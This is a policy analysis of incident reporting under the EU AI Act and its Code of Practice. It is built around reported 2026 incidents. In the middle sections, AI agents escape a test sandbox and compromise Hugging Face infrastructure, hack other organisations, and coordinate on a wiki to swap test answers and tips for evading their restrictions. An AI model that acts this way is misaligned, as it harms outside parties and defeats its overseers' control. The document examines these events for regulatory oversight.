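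On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a form for these reports. Its fields follow the list in Commitment 9 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). The Commission said the form would make reporting more consistent and transparent (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, 2025).

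Both the Commission and the Code state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make it easier for a company's lawyers to agree to report in a doubtful case. However, the AI Office could still fine a company whose report revealed that it had neglected a known risk.

The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, which covers high-risk systems, sets a "large scale" threshold for reporting infringements of fundamental rights. The guidance does not cover Article 55(1)(c), so a model provider cannot be sure that the threshold applies to it. In the hiring case, the provider might have to report even a single unlawful rejection.

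### How a model provider learns of harm

Suppose the retailer discovers in 2028 that its hiring tool has been rejecting women because the underlying model, which carries systemic risk, is biased. The retailer and the software company must both alert the national authority, but neither has to tell the model company unless a contract requires it.

The software company has a practical reason to contact the model company, because it cannot repair the model itself. But it may instead write a workaround or switch to a competitor's model, and then the model company may never learn about the problem.

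The model company could also hear the news from the authorities. Once the national authority has notified the Commission, the AI Office could question the model company, but the Act doesn't require the Commission to pass the information on. Article 89 lets a downstream provider complain to the AI Office that a model company has infringed the Act, but a software company that has only noticed odd results may not want to accuse its supplier of breaking the law.

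The Code requires the model companies that sign it to make it easy for downstream providers, users and others to report incidents, for example by telling them which channels to use. The companies must also look for incidents themselves, in media and police reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that one of the Code's monitoring methods is to watch public forums for patterns of use.

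So the model company has to accept incident reports from its customers, but they don't have to send it any. This works best when customers use the model through the company's own servers, where the company can see at least some of the traffic. If anyone can download the model, the company may not know who its downstream providers are.

### The incidents of 2026

The known incidents of 2026 all involved *agents*, AI programs that carry out tasks without a person guiding each step. None of them reached the model provider through this supply chain, and in the best-documented cases the company that developed the model was also running it.

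In July 2026, during a test of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Tech Policy Press reported that two OpenAI models powered the agent involved. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and notified the AI Office. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said on 31 July that its own models had hacked into three organisations during testing.

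The Hugging Face case shows why the Act needs a separate duty for model providers, because only Article 55(1)(c) could have required anyone to tell the authorities. Articles 73 and 26(5) would not have applied even if the high-risk rules had already been in force, since no high-risk system was involved. A cybersecurity test is not one of the uses in Annex III, and the models were not part of a regulated product. OpenAI was running its own models, so there was no outside deployer to report the incident. Hugging Face was the victim, and the Act does not require victims to report.

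The next case became public on 4 September, when researchers revealed that thousands of OpenAI agents had taken over DSEwiki, a little-used German-language site for programmers, and left about 18,000 messages there. The agents had swapped answers to test questions and tips on getting around their restrictions. The takeover happened in the spring, before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, and Reuters had established that the company's leadership had known for weeks.

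On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters, "We have indeed received an incident report," according to an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle, *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) and ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) named OpenAI as the sender. Regnier added that reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they intend to take. He would not say when the report had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay".

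It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that the company had reported the Hugging Face hack but not the wiki incident. Perhaps Regnier was referring to the Hugging Face report when he answered a question about the wiki, and most of the press misunderstood him. This is a guess, and the Commission has not published any report that would settle it.

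The same Euractiv article covered a third OpenAI incident, on which the Commission was clearer. On 11 September, independent researchers said that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal report.

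The Commission did not say that OpenAI *should* have submitted a report, and the company itself made the first judgment about its own agents. If OpenAI is right, there was little to report. In the researchers' account, there was at least an attempted attack, though a failed attempt may cause none of the harms in the definition of a serious incident.

### The Commission's questions

The Commission's tone hardened during September. On 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

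The Commission had already said that it would first try technical discussions with companies and use its formal powers if these proved insufficient, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. It roughly followed that approach with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

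Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. She did not name them. In a speech on 14 October, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The AI Office would not have to ask for the number of incidents if it could rely on incident reports.

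On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026).

### Does the duty cover models under test?

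Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The text of the Act suggests several ways a future incident could fall outside the reporting duty.

The first concerns release. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the breach was an internal research model it had never released. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of models before they go on the market, and lawyers told the press in October that this puts such tests outside the Act. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a temporary trial of an AI system outside the laboratory to gather data, and OpenAI had not planned such a trial on Hugging Face.

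Good arguments support the opposite view. Recital 115 covers incidents from a model's development as well as its use, and development usually comes before release. The Commission's guidelines also treat everything that a company develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. If OpenAI's research model shared such a run with a product already on sale, the company could hardly claim that the two were separate models. The duty may also apply because of the second model in the Hugging Face incident, if that model was already on the market.

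Recital 97 supports both sides. It says that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations" under the Act, but its next sentence says that the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used only for research, development and prototyping before release.

People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory may be easier to defend for a company with products on the market, which must assess their risks anyway, than for a laboratory that has not yet released anything. Such a laboratory might have no duty to report an incident, even one that was just as dangerous.

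A break-in at another company fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which has a five-day reporting deadline. Article 3(49) does not include that category, and neither the Code nor the Commission's guidelines can change the Act. A company that had not signed the Code might therefore argue that it must report a break-in only if it caused one of the Act's four kinds of harm. The Court of Justice would make the final decision, but it has not yet had such a case.

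The wiki takeover is an even harder case. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and no one has shown damage to property. Anyone can edit the site, so the agents did not need to break in to post there. Hennis therefore concludes that the takeover probably fell below the Act's threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, likewise found that the Code has no deadline for this kind of event.

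Yet a regulator would want to hear early about agents that coordinate for weeks to get around their restrictions. Under the Code, if near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the company must reassess its safety framework. Near misses can also be grounds for updating the report on the model that the company gives the AI Office. The Office might therefore eventually read about such an event, but the 2- to 15-day deadlines for serious incidents would not apply.

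The evidence on how OpenAI interprets the threshold depends on whether it reported the wiki, which is disputed. If it did, it probably went further than the Act required. Hennis suggests that OpenAI had little to lose by doing so, because a report is not an admission, and that a narrow reading would have looked bad just after it had promised to disclose more. If it reported only Hugging Face, Euractiv's inference that OpenAI reads "serious incident" rather narrowly is more convincing. On 16 September, the company published its own framework for reporting misalignment (models taking actions that their developers did not intend) and disclosed further cases. A voluntary framework can fill part of the gap, but the company can change it.

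### Relying on the companies

Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts. In the EU this is true in practice, though not quite in law. The AI Office did not discover the wiki takeover, and it was outside researchers, not OpenAI, who publicly disclosed both the takeover and the RubyGems incident.

An open letter to the European Council in November makes a similar complaint. Its signatories include the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. They argue that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

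The EU says the law is strong enough. It forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of massive fines or even bans, as Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports. That threat should discourage a company from hiding an incident that its staff already know about. The Commission has also launched a tool for employees to report illegal conduct confidentially. But neither helps much when nobody at the company has noticed what its AI agents are doing. The unit with enforcement powers had 36 people when those powers took effect in August, according to The Next Web, although Fortune reported that the AI Office was adding 38 more.

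As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since adopted its own law, but officials there said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, raises a different problem, which is that the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident. Under the Code, the company analyses the causes itself and sends the AI Office its conclusions. Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate a model, and to appoint independent experts to do so, only if the company's information is insufficient or the Office is investigating systemic risks. Whether anyone outside OpenAI and Anthropic examines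 the models involved may therefore depend on how the two companies reply to the requests for information.
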